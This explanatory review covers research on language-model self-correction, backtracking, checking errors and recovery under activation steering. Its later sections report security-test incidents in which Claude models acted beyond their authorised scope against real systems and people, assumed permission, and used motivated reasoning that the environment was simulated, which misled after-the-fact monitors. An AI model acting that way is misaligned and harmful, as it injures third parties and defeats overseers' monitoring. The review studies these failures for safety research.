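Intrinsic self-correction is a model's attempt to correct its own answer without feedback from people, tools or other models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, review their own answers for problems, and then answer again using those reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

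| Model | Maths, first answer | After one review | After two reviews | Common sense, first answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model improved after a review. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4 Turbo's small losses could be due to chance, but Llama 2's losses were too large for chance to explain.

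Huang and colleagues found measurement flaws in earlier studies that had reported benefits from self-correction. Some had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one of the options. Another study had left some instructions out of the first prompt and included them in the request for a revision. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt of that study's writing task, the score for the first attempt rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and revising then lowered it to 75.1.

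The same study tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, got 83.0% of the maths problems right. A majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake, so it did not meet the condition for useful revision. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The request to review an answer may have made things worse, because it implies that something is wrong. The wrong options in the common-sense test often look relevant, so a model that assumes its first answer was wrong can easily find another.

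### What reasoning models do now

Those results come from models that predate the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is right. Mistakes in the reasoning don't lower the reward, so a model that makes an error and corrects it gets the same reward as one that never made it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how well models recover from an error that someone else has planted. The error appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and the wording is the same in both cases. For example, the planted text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer and calculated

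blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is in its own reply) / (success when the error is in the user's message)

The blind spot score runs from 0, when a model recovers from errors in its own reply as well as from the same errors in the user's message, to 1, when it recovers only from those in the user's message. The average was 0.645 across 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths. The models therefore often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it.

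Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. On school maths problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The table shows the average percentage of right answers after an error in the model's own reply, for several models and their reasoning versions or modes.

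| Model without reasoning | Ordinary reply | With "Wait" added after the error | Reasoning version or mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Adding the word "Wait" brought most of these models close to the performance of their reasoning versions and reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the 14 models. Much of what reasoning training adds on this test therefore seems to be the habit of reconsidering, not a new ability to find the right answer.

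Training data is a likely reason that models don't habitually reconsider their answers. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in training examples. The typical response contained none in ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 respectively in two datasets written by reasoning models. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though over 98% of the traces were not about maths, so it had probably learned to reconsider, not just to solve maths problems.

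A model with a small blind spot can still fail to recover from most errors. On the hardest of the three sets of problems, the retrained Llama had a blind spot of only 0.21, but it reached the right answer 23% of the time after an error in its own reply and 30% after one in the user's message.

Planted errors also differ from the ones that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then put each one in a user message to the model that had made it. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least that many when they first made the errors. A model may not have known enough to catch the others, in which case reconsidering would not have helped.

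To find out what suppresses correction, Tsui recorded the activations of two small models at the last token of each error. For each model, Tsui subtracted the average for errors in the user's message from the average for errors in the model's own reply to get a direction in activation space. When Tsui shifted the activations along this direction towards those for the user's errors, the models corrected more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size generally made little difference. A direction computed on one set of problems also worked on the others.

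Models may be lenient with their own work, or the layout of the conversation may explain the result. The model has to write a fresh reply after an error in the user's message, but it could simply stop after an error in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, and so describes the direction as one for conversational role rather than authorship. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. It may lead to correction because, in ordinary text, people who write "wait" usually go on to change their minds.

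### What makes a model turn back

Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted. When a model leaves a line of reasoning or a possible answer to explore an alternative, researchers call this backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the origin of backtracking by comparing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek trained to reason.

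They had the reasoning model write 300 passages of reasoning and marked the places where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same text and computed

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation elsewhere in the reasoning)

The best results came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, typically around the start of the preceding sentence. Adding v to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but when Ward and colleagues added v to the base model's activations, it didn't backtrack at all. A direction computed in the same way from the reasoning model's own activations was similar to v, with a cosine of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and it also had no effect on the base model.

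The base model therefore already represented something that often precedes a change of course, and reasoning training seems to have connected this to backtracking. It is not clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract. This could be doubt about the last step, or a sense that a step is complete and this is a natural place to try something else.

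The direction is at most part of the mechanism, since it was often active when the model did not backtrack and sometimes inactive when it did. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several triggers that work together. Random noise in the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though v had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. Backtracking also doesn't always mean that a model has found a mistake, because it may go back to confirm an answer that is already right.

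### Checking before the answer is ready

A model may also check its work and miss an error that it has the knowledge to catch. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) showed how this happens in four small language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short solutions to addition problems and judged whether they were valid. In one kind of error, only the sum is wrong, as when a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 but correctly concludes that Jane has 13 apples. In another, only the conclusion is wrong. Three of the models judged most of these solutions correctly, and the fourth judged about 60% correctly.

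The four models did much worse when the solution repeated the same wrong number, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12.4% of these cases right. Yet all four gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sums themselves.

The models were mainly checking whether two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads, that respond when the digits in the sum agree with the digits in the conclusion. If the solution repeats the wrong number, these heads respond to the match and the model tends to accept the solution. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with outputs from a solution whose numbers did not match, Qwen detected many more of the repeated errors.

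The models compute the right sum, but too late to use it in the check. A linear probe could read the correct result only from the higher layers, whereas the comparison takes place in the middle ones. To make the result available earlier, Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen's activations from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated result, and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the ordinary ones. The model's existing mechanism could therefore use the right answer when it was available early enough.

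Writing out the reasoning might solve this problem without anyone editing the activations. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the result is part of the input for every later token and is available from the first layer, so the heads that compare numbers can use it. This may be one reason reasoning models check their work better, but the study did not test it. The study's problems involved only adding two single-digit numbers, and larger models may compute and check in a different order.

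### Recovering while the disturbance continues

In all of these experiments, the cause of the error had ended by the time the model could correct it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026) examines what a model does when the cause continues. Graziano, whose attention schema theory inspired the ball-catching agents, was a co-author.

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 questions about how to do something, such as calculate a probability. At every token of the reply, they added a feature unrelated to the question to the model's activations, a method called steering. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of components, many of which people can interpret. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each reply into separate attempts wherever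 the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100 for how well it answered the question. The researchers set the strength of each feature so that the first attempt would score about 30.

In one example, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the subject of body positions while it explained probability. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

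Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of them. The other four models improved on their first attempt in fewer than 1% of replies. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart, so steering must have caused the restarts. These figures exclude replies that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart. Llama-3.3-70B is the largest of the five models, but the experiment cannot show whether its size, design or training made the difference.

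To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared Llama's activations when replies were paired with the right questions and when the same replies were paired with the wrong ones. They found 26 features that differed and switched them off during steering. In another experiment, they left the features on and told the model in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

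| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Replies with a restart | Replies that improved after a restart | Share of restarts that led to improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The fall from 3.8% to 2.8% is small, but with almost 5,000 replies in each condition it is unlikely to be due to chance. Switching off random features that were about as active had no clear effect. On 20 new questions, switching off the 26 features reduced successful recoveries by 30–45%. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happen without them. Together, they are also not a simple detector of off-topic text, since about half were more active when the reply matched the question.

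Neither change had much effect on whether a restart succeeded. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial replies containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and then a proper answer. The more of these replies the training included, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that reasoning traces helped the same model recover from planted errors. The difference may be that a planted error has no further effect once the model has read it, whereas steering continues to distort the second attempt. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this distortion could put a limit on success that their training did not raise. Alternatively, the model may have learned only to imitate the words of a correction. Steering the model during training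 might have taught it to resist, but McKenzie and colleagues did not do this.

### Reading the page or sensing the push?

When a model restarts its answer under steering, it may be reacting to the off-topic text it has just written. This is a simpler explanation than the model detecting that someone is altering its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies in which the model had recovered, and giving them to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own reply. Any disturbance in its activations therefore came from the text alone. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for a matched set under steering. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

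The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer. By Lindsey's criterion of internality, these restarts are not evidence of introspection. The 26 features become more active before the model announces its mistake, but by then the model can already read the off-topic text.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on the subject afterwards, with the steering still active. Once it has written some relevant text, that text should make more relevant text likely. To measure this effect, the researchers used 447 cases of recovery and compared how well three kinds of steered text answered the question:

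- Text with nothing before it scored 8.7.
- Text that followed a relevant passage, written without steering and as long as the model's corrected text, scored 30.4.
- The text that the model had written after its own correction scored 54.5.

A relevant passage thus accounts for a bit less than half of the improvement. The rest might come from something inside the model that resists the steering, or from the text itself, since "Wait, I made a mistake" warns against a particular error and an ordinary relevant passage does not. The comparison may also favour the model's own corrections, because the researchers chose cases where the model had recovered but did not select the other texts for success.

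The taxi network recovered from most of its position errors without any sign of detecting them. Llama goes further in that it writes that it has made a mistake, but it seems to find the mistake by reading its own output. This kind of recovery could make a model harder to manipulate through its activations. It could also interfere with developers who steer a model to make it safer, because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

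### Mistaken beliefs about the situation

An agent that works for hours can also be wrong about where it is, like the robot vacuum carried to another room. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

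In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It treated the evidence as simulated in 72% of steps and did not address the question in the rest.

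That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Anthropic asked the separate copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. In a second experiment, Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 the same sort of question, whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, soon after it settled on a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. The figure later fell almost to zero, even though the evidence was accumulating. It rose again to about 40% after the system replaced the long record of the run with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the model's own earlier text had been sustaining the mistake.

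Anthropic replayed part of the run with clearer signs that the target was real, which changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At one point, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the planned step in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet and not a replica made it abandon the step every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

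Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when that message came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also affect how it interprets new evidence. In the taxi network, a record of correct positions could outweigh a wrong one, but in a long run that starts from a false belief, the record itself is wrong.

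Two other models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, though in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so correcting this belief was enough to change its behaviour in many cases.

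Anthropic initially reported that the models acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation, but it now considers that conclusion too strong to draw from what the models wrote. Its readings of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggest that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but one of the tools Anthropic used can produce false information.

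### Knowing when asked

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a sharper form of the same problem when it tested Mythos 5 in July 2026 on a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that the worst of these actions caused no real-world harm.

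Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run with several models. A simulator supplied the results of every action, so nothing reached the real internet. Each replay began from a summary of the work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the plan's target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

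With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the planned action was harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it took the action in every sample when left to continue. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the action then stopped the model in all but 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often took the action in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap.

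One explanation is that the models don't assess the harm until someone asks about it, so they have no assessment to act on during the task. Of the runs in which a model went ahead, only 11–57%, depending on the model, contained written reasoning that mentioned the possibility of real harm. But this cannot explain the runs in which a model did mention it and continued anyway.

In those runs, models often argued that the person or the surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that a person used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the person was real. If the models had merely been careless, they should have made mistakes in both directions, so this looks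 more like reasoning that serves to justify carrying on.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models could monitor the situation when asked, but this monitoring often did not control their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Counterfactual reflection training, which trains a model on answers to questions that nobody asks during the task, is one attempt to make a model's answers and its behavior on tasks agree.

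The replays really were simulations, a weakness that is hard to avoid. A model that said so was right, and its behaviour may not show what it would do to a real person. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that did not show the gap, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when they were real. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators take harmful actions seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

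Biased reasoning can also prevent correction from outside. Anthropic ran new monitors on its own incidents. These monitors read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A separate set of monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, reliably caught this behaviour.
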